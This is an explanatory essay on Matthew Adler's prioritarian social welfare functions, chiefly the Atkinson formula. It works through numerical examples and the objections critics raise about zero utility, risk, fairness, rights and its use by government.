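Continuous prioritarian rules differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. Adler prefers the Atkinson SWF, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, which gives each outcome this score:

- If γ is not 1, the score is the sum of u^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) over everyone's utility u.
- If γ = 1, the score is the sum of ln u, the natural logarithm of each utility.

The parameter γ (gamma) is greater than zero, since setting it at 0 would give the utilitarian rule. A very small gain to someone with utility u has a weight of 1/u^γ, so a person with half as much well-being as another gets twice the weight when γ = 1 and four times when γ = 2.

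Suppose a policy lowers one person's utility from 10 to 9 and raises that of n others from 100 to 101. When γ = 1, the loss is ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.1054 and each gain is ln 101 − ln 100 = 0.00995, so it takes 11 gains to outweigh the loss. When γ = 2, the loss is 1/9 − 1/10 = 1/90 and each gain is 1/100 − 1/101 = 1/10,100, so it takes 113 gains.

| Rule | Smallest n for which the gains outweigh the loss |
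|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 |
| Atkinson, γ = 1/2 | 4 |
| Atkinson, γ = 1 | 11 |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 113 |
| Leximin | Never |

Adler arrives at this formula from the way he measures well-being. His scale has a meaningful zero, at nonexistence, but no natural unit, so multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number should not change the ranking of outcomes. Many prioritarian rules fail this requirement. One such rule adds 1 to each utility, takes logarithms and sums them. Summing logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the numbers, so for Ann and Ben the rule gives 21 × 8 = 168 for x and 13 × 13 = 169 for y, and ranks y higher. If an analyst halves all the utilities by choosing a larger unit, x becomes (10, 3.5) and y becomes (6, 6). The products are then 11 × 4.5 = 49.5 for x and 7 × 7 = 49 for y, so the rule ranks x higher.

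To pass the test, a rule must give a person at 10 the same priority over a person at 20 as it gives a person at 100 over a person at 200. Relative weights can then depend only on the ratio of two people's utilities. Weights with this property are powers of utility, 1/u^γ, and integrating them over a gain produces the Atkinson formula. The logarithm appears at γ = 1 because it is the integral of 1/u.

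### Lives at or below zero

The formula fails for people whose lives are no better than nonexistence. At a utility of exactly zero, the score is undefined if γ is 1 or more. Below zero, the problem depends on γ. When γ = 1/2, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. When γ = 3, it gives the worse life a higher score. A life at −2 scores −1/8 and a life at −1 scores −1/2, so helping the person counts as making the outcome worse.

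Adler acknowledges this as a significant downside in a footnote to *Measuring Social Welfare*, his 2019 introduction to the subject, but Nebel thinks it is fatal. A single person whose life is worth not living can leave the sum undefined, and no government can be certain that its population includes no such person. Moving the zero point down to the worst life in any available outcome does not help. Suppose two people are equally miserable, and a government can either raise both by 1 or raise one of them by 3. With their present level as zero and γ = 1/2, helping both is better. If the government could also make both of them worse off by 100, the zero point would drop and helping only one would become better, even though an option that nobody would choose should not change the ranking of the other two.

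The problem extends beyond Atkinson's formula. Nebel proves that no continuous prioritarian rule can cover both positive and negative utilities and keep the same ranking whenever all utilities are multiplied by a constant. He would give up the multiplication test. In the rule that adds 1 before taking logarithms, the 1 can be an amount of well-being, so an analyst who halves the utilities must halve it too. The comparison becomes 10.5 × 4 = 42 for x against 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25 for y, so y still ranks higher. If this is right, Adler can keep his case for priority to the worse off, but he loses his main reason for choosing the Atkinson version.

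### Why whole lifetimes?

Adler gives priority to people whose lives as a whole go badly, rather than to people who are having a bad year. Suppose someone has 4 units of well-being in the first half of her life and 10 in the second, but could have had 3 and 12 by studying harder when young. If lifetime well-being is the sum of the two halves, studying raises it from 14 to 15. But a rule that gives priority to bad periods, for instance by adding the logarithms of the two halves, can rank studying as worse, since 3 × 12 is less than 4 × 10, even though studying is better for her and affects nobody else.

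In a review of the book, the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that prioritizing people by lifetime well-being neglects those in urgent but temporary need. Someone in agony after a long and happy life can have less priority than someone comfortable whose life has gone worse overall. Adler's account gives the person in agony a strong claim if relief would add a lot to her lifetime well-being. But if helping either person would add the same amount, the person with the worse life overall has priority, and many people would still want to relieve the agony first. Adler recognizes that such judgements have force in the draft, where he attributes a similar challenge to the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. He still uses lifetime well-being in later work, including *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*.

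### Does priority protect the worst off?

Hausman also complained that Adler's rule still sacrifices the worst off, and the worked example supports this. With γ = 1, one person falls from 10 to 9 so that eleven people who are already ten times as well off can rise by 1%. Adler can tell her that her claim counted for more than ten times as much as anyone else's, and that fairness requires a decision to be justifiable to each person on balance, without giving anyone a veto. But Nagel also suggested comparing claims one pair at a time, which would have protected her because her claim is stronger than any single claim on the other side. Adler leaves that suggestion out and adds the claims up. His rule weighs claims differently from the utilitarian rule, but both let many small gains outweigh one person's loss.

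Hausman also objected that when two people are both well off, as Donald Trump and Mitt Romney are, he doubted that fairness gives the less well off of them a stronger claim. A rule that gave priority only to people below some threshold would avoid this objection, but Adler rejects such rules because they break the Pigou-Dalton principle above the threshold. Adler could add that both men's claims would weigh very little against a poor person's. Still, the Atkinson formula makes the objection harder to answer, because it gives someone with half as much well-being as another person the same relative priority whether the two are destitute or flourishing.

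The legal scholar Robin West, reviewing the book for Jotwell, questioned the intuition behind giving priority to the worse off. Parfit, adapting a case of Nagel's, imagined a parent who can move to a city, where one child, who is sick, can get treatment, or to a suburb, which would be better for the other, who is healthy. Parfit gave the healthy and the sick child utilities of (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb. People who choose the city seem to reject utilitarianism, since the suburb has the higher total. West suggests that they may not believe the numbers. They may think that a healthy child will do well almost anywhere and that treatment would relieve terrible suffering, in which case the city has the higher total.

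Parfit stipulates numbers that rule that out, but West argues that people's intuitions may not reflect the stipulation. The case of Arthur and Bob is less vulnerable to this problem, because both men have exactly one unit at stake and nobody has to believe that a sick child gains little from treatment. Even there, a reader may picture Bob as poor and assume that whatever he gets will do him more good. People are used to comparing gains in money and have very little practice comparing gains in well-being that are equal by definition.

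### Choosing gamma

Hausman's remaining complaint was that nothing fixes the weights. Neither the principles in the table nor the multiplication test determines the value of γ. In later work Adler treats the choice as a moral judgement and suggests making it by considering leaky transfers, in which the worse-off person gains less than the better-off person loses. Suppose a government transfers a small amount of well-being from someone at 100 to someone at 10, and 95% of it is lost on the way. The transfer is an improvement only if gains at 10 count for more than twenty times as much as gains at 100, which requires a γ above about 1.3.

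Parfit's example of the children is another test of the Atkinson rule. With his numbers, the rule favours the suburb when γ = 1, and favours the city only when γ is above about 1.9. At that level, a small gain to someone at 10 counts for at least 75 times as much as the same gain to someone at 100, so a small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one would be worthwhile even if 98% of it were lost. A parent who would choose the city but finds that much waste unacceptable must give up one of those judgements or the Atkinson formula.

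## Objections over risk, fairness and use in government

Governments rarely know exactly what a policy will do, so Adler needs a way to rank policies that could each have several outcomes. As Voorhoeve describes the method, the analyst scores every possible outcome with the SWF, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The policy with the highest total is best.

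Adler gives extra weight to badly off people within each outcome and then averages across outcomes. An analyst could instead average first, working out each person's expected utility, and then give extra weight to people with poor prospects. Unlike Adler's method, this alternative respects ex ante Pareto, the principle that a policy is better if it gives someone a better prospect and no one a worse one.

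Voorhoeve's examples involve two people, Arthur and Bob, and two equally likely states of the world. The table gives his four policies with specific numbers. Each policy's score comes from Adler's formula with γ = 1, which adds the logarithms of the two men's well-being in each state and averages the totals over the two states.

| Policy | State 1 (Arthur, Bob) | State 2 (Arthur, Bob) | Expected utilities | Score |
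|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | −0.446 |
| b | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.62, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.81 | −0.478 |
| c | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.80 | −0.462 |
| d | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.71, 0.90 | −0.462 |

### Better prospects, worse outcomes

Both men have a better prospect under b than under a, but Adler's rule ranks a higher. Whichever state occurs, b leaves one man at 1 and the other at 0.62. When γ = 1, the outcome with the larger product of utilities ranks higher, and b's product is 0.62 while a's is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A vaccination campaign can have the same structure if it improves everyone's prospects but is certain to harm a few people. Such a policy can still rank higher under the rule if the harm is smaller. If the loser under b ended up at 0.65, b's product would be 0.65, which is larger than a's.

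Adler defends option a by pointing out that it has the better outcome in both states. An official who chose option b would know in advance that she would prefer a once she learned the facts, and Adler thinks a basic principle of rationality therefore requires her to choose a now. Voorhoeve adds, on Adler's behalf, that Arthur and Bob agree on b only because neither knows which of them will lose. With full information, one of them would object, and he would have the stronger claim.

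This is a good defence of option a for anyone who already gives priority to the worse off. Utilitarians don't face the problem, because option b has the higher total in both states, at 1.62 against 1.60, as well as the better prospects. Adler accepts in the draft that no method of applying a prioritarian SWF to uncertain choices can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and the principles that seem to capture the essence of consequentialism, and he gives up ex ante Pareto.

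### A gamble that affects only Arthur

Policy c is a harder case for Adler. Bob has 0.8 whatever happens, so on the claims account of fairness only Arthur has a claim, and c gives him the better prospect. If things go badly, the official can tell Arthur that she took the risk for his sake. Adler's rule still ranks a above c, because the average logarithm of Arthur's well-being is lower under c (−0.239) than under a (−0.223).

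Adler's defence of a against b doesn't apply to the choice between a and c. The official cannot say that she would prefer a once she knew the facts, because c has the better outcome in state 1. The two men's interests also don't conflict.

Adler's way of measuring well-being makes this result more awkward. In the draft, he rules out caution about well-being itself, so a rational spectator who cares only about Arthur has to prefer a gamble that gives him an average of 0.81 to a certain 0.80. The rule therefore requires more caution on Arthur's behalf than Arthur, or anyone who cares only about him, could rationally show.

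Under policy d, Arthur bears the same risk of falling to 0.62, but the chance of a gain goes to Bob. Arthur will be worse off than Bob in either state. Voorhoeve argues that it is easier to justify exposing Arthur to a risk for his own benefit than for Bob's, so some risks should be acceptable under c and unacceptable under d. But Adler's rule gives c and d the same score. With γ = 1, the rule accepts both gambles if Arthur's possible loss is below 0.16 and rejects both if the loss is above that.

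Treating c and d differently would be a problem for Adler. Their outcomes are identical in state 2, and in state 1 they differ only in which man has 1 and which has 0.8. If outcomes are ranked impartially, anyone who thinks c is better must say that one policy can be better than another even though its outcome is certain to be no better, which is hard for a consequentialist to accept. But Adler also argues for priority by asking what can be justified to each person separately, and an official can give Arthur a justification for c that she cannot give him for d.

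### Fleurbaey's proposal

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a compromise in 2010. His rule replaces each outcome's score with its "equally distributed equivalent", the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value. For two people and γ = 1, this level is the square root of the product of their utilities. Policy a has a value of 0.8. Policy c has values of 0.894 and 0.704 in the two states, which average 0.799, so Fleurbaey's rule also narrowly rejects Arthur's gamble.

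Fleurbaey's rule ranks policies differently from Adler's when people's fortunes rise and fall together. Suppose a fifth policy gives both men 1 in state 1 and 0.62 in state 2. Its average value is 0.81, so Fleurbaey's rule ranks it above a, and both men also prefer it to a. Adler's rule gives it a score of −0.478 and ranks it below a.

Adler is drawn to Fleurbaey's proposal because he finds ex ante Pareto attractive when no outcome contains any inequality. Voorhoeve thinks Adler cannot consistently adopt it, because Adler denies that inequality is unfair in itself. The proposal allows the shared gamble but forbids Arthur's because Arthur's would leave the two men unequal.

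The proposal also conflicts with separability. If an analyst leaves Bob out of the calculation because c does not affect him, Fleurbaey's rule compares Arthur's average of 0.81 with a certain 0.80 and accepts c. Including Bob reverses the result. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, still defends his own rule, now called "ex post prioritarianism", and discusses Fleurbaey's as an alternative.

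### Fair chances and equal rights

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery to criticize Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, one of whom is Arthur. Whoever gets the dose will have a utility of 1 and the other 0.5. The hospital can give the dose to Arthur outright or toss a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer, but Adler's rule ranks the two options equally because either result of the toss would be as good as giving the dose to Arthur.

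A rule that gave priority to people with poor prospects would favour the toss, since it gives each man an expected utility of 0.75. In his draft, Adler rejects the principle behind this rule, ex ante Pigou-Dalton, for the same reason he rejects ex ante Pareto. After the toss, one man is as badly off as he would have been without it. If losing a fair toss hurts less than being passed over, the utilities should reflect that, and Adler's rule would then favour the toss. But Diamond's example holds the utilities fixed, so anyone who still prefers the toss has to value the fair chance itself.

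A similar objection concerns rights. Suppose the members of two societies are equally well off, but only one society has equal rights. Any SWF must rank the two societies as equally good, whatever its formula or value of γ, because it depends only on utilities.

In an interview with Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), *What Public Policy Can Be*, Adler asks why he should care about rights as such when his concern is welfare. He also says that hierarchy and subordination have a huge effect on people's well-being. An SWF would therefore usually rank a real society lower for having unequal rights. But the two societies in the example have equal well-being, so a welfarist can only reply that the inequality of rights doesn't matter in that case, which will satisfy few readers who find the example troubling.

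Adler concedes more about opportunity, agreeing with the philosopher Richard Arneson that justice is strictly concerned with people's opportunity for welfare. He thinks the social welfare function should be adjusted along lines developed by the economist John Roemer. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) offers a formula of this general kind, which sorts people into types and has a parameter, θ, for aversion to unequal opportunity. At θ = 0 the formula is utilitarian. When θ is infinite and utility is proportional to income, it depends only on the type with the lowest average income.

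Suppose two equally large types have average incomes of 10 and 30 under one policy and 18 and 20 under another. The utilitarian version ranks the first policy higher because its overall average is 20 rather than 19, while the version with infinite θ ranks the second higher because its worse-off type averages 18 rather than 10. This kind of formula can reflect unequal life chances, but the two societies would still be ranked as equally good if their members had the same income prospects.

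### Should officials use it?

Voorhoeve worries that agencies would need to know the quality of life of everyone affected. This problem is slightly less serious under Adler's rule than under Fleurbaey's. Adler's rule adds up a separate score for each person, so an analyst can estimate each person's risks without also knowing whose fortunes will rise or fall together, as Fleurbaey's rule requires.

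Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek object more generally to planning by officials, arguing that knowledge about what makes people better off is scattered across society and that no government can collect it. Others, such as Gordon Tullock, add that officials pursue their own interests like anyone else. Rival interest groups already commission competing cost-benefit analyses, and they could do the same with SWFs, which would give them more assumptions to dispute.

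Adler replies by separating moral evaluation from legal duty. An SWF may correctly identify the best policy even if a law telling officials to use it would have bad results. He compares this with traffic law, where replacing speed limits with an instruction to drive at the morally appropriate speed would be disastrous. Whether agencies should use SWFs depends on the abilities and motives of their staff. The draft notes that research is mixed on whether laws requiring cost-benefit analysis make regulation more efficient, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting more from SWFs, which are harder to use.

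In her Jotwell review, West asked, "Where are the people in all of this?" She wondered whether Adler's form of argument was compatible with democracy or would be reserved for elites. She suggested that civic education might teach people to give priority to the worse off.

Adler partly answered this in the 2023 interview. He said that an unelected civil servant who applied whichever SWF she liked would exceed her legal role, but that legislators can choose one when deciding how to vote, and presidents can do so within their legal discretion. Citizens can use their own when they vote or give money away. He also said that, for a welfarist, democracy has no fundamental moral value and is justified because it tends to make people better off. His answer covers who may choose an SWF, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks people have a right to a say in decisions even when experts would decide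 better.

West also questioned Adler's reliance on moral intuitions. Adler wants moral criticism to be independent of existing social norms, which is one reason he replaces people's actual preferences with idealized ones. But society shapes intuitions as well as preferences. West observed that a preference that other people live chastely is not very different from an intuition that chastity is a virtue. Adler's method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. This can expose inconsistencies, but it might not correct a bias that affects all of someone's judgements.

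### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Adler thinks the best argument for cost-benefit analysis comes from the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow. Kaplow accepts a social welfare function (SWF) as the foundation for policy but would use it directly only in the tax system, while other agencies would apply cost-benefit analysis.

The example of the city that can afford only one repair shows why this division of labour is attractive. If the city chooses the street repair, worth $200 to the rich resident, and moves $150 from that resident to the poor one through taxes, the rich resident gains $50 and the poor resident gains $150. Both are better off than if the city had repaired the bedroom, which is worth $100 to the poor resident. Regulations that consistently favour people with low incomes can discourage work, as taxes can, because people who earn more lose some of the benefit.

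Adler says he does not find the argument fully persuasive. Its most obvious weakness is that the legislature may never make the transfer, leaving the poor resident with a damp bedroom and no compensation. Sen made the same complaint about the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that compensation be possible. Taxes also cannot compensate people who die because an agency rejected a safety rule. The argument is strongest where losses are small and financial and the tax system can identify the losers.

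### Reception and later use

Voorhoeve, a philosopher, called Adler a "grandmaster of the moral evaluation of public policy" and thought many of his arguments succeeded, but not his argument about how to treat risk. West, a lawyer, was more enthusiastic. She hoped the book would break the dominance of cost-benefit analysis in legal scholarship and return utilitarian thinking about law to its original concern with suffering and happiness.

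She also asked why Adler needed a spectator's idealized preferences when he could discuss well-being directly. Adler has since moved some way towards her position. In 2023 he said that any account of well-being will be some kind of theory of objective goods, and that evaluators should defer to autonomous people on how to balance those goods in their own lives.

Economists' opinions are easier to find on Adler's shorter and more accessible book, *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), which usually assumes a single measure of well-being instead of a set of conflicting ones. Baujard (2021), in *Matthew D. Adler, Measuring Social Welfare*, points out that the choice of measure influences both how evaluators see a situation and what they recommend. The bookseller Akademika quotes her praise for Adler as one of the first to bring the theory to a general audience and connect it with policy, which is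 mainly praise for making existing economics usable. Kaplow accepts the theory but still wants most agencies to keep cost-benefit analysis.

Adler and the physician Ole Norheim edited *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), which applies the approach to taxation, climate, health, education and the COVID-19 pandemic. One chapter, *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation*, compares how cost-benefit analysis and the utilitarian and prioritarian rules value a small reduction in someone's risk of death. Under the two rules, this value is the rate at which social welfare rises as the risk falls.

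Suppose a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old would have lifetime utilities of 20 and 70 if they died now, and that survival would add 10 to each. A utilitarian gives the same value to reducing either person's risk of death by a given amount. A prioritarian with γ = 1 gives about three times as much value to reducing the young person's risk, because ln(30/20) is about three times ln(80/70). Textbook cost-benefit analysis tends to favour whichever person is richer. Adler's 2025 book develops this comparison at length.

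In November 2023, the Biden administration issued guidance allowing federal agencies to use distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a survey on how much priority the public wants to give the worse off. In it, 2,068 British adults rated the importance of an extra unit of utility for people at different levels of utility. Their answers fit the Atkinson formula best with a γ of 0.48. If utility is measured from the same zero as Adler's, a small gain to someone at 10 then counts for about three times as much as the same gain to someone at 100. A small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one would be worthwhile even if up to two-thirds of it were lost. However, Parfit's parent would have to choose the suburb under the same γ.

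Adler would not treat this figure as the correct value of γ. He said in the interview that if everyone else in the country were utilitarian, he might reconsider his view but would have no democratic obligation to change it. A civil servant without the authority to choose a value of γ might still have good reason to use the public's value.
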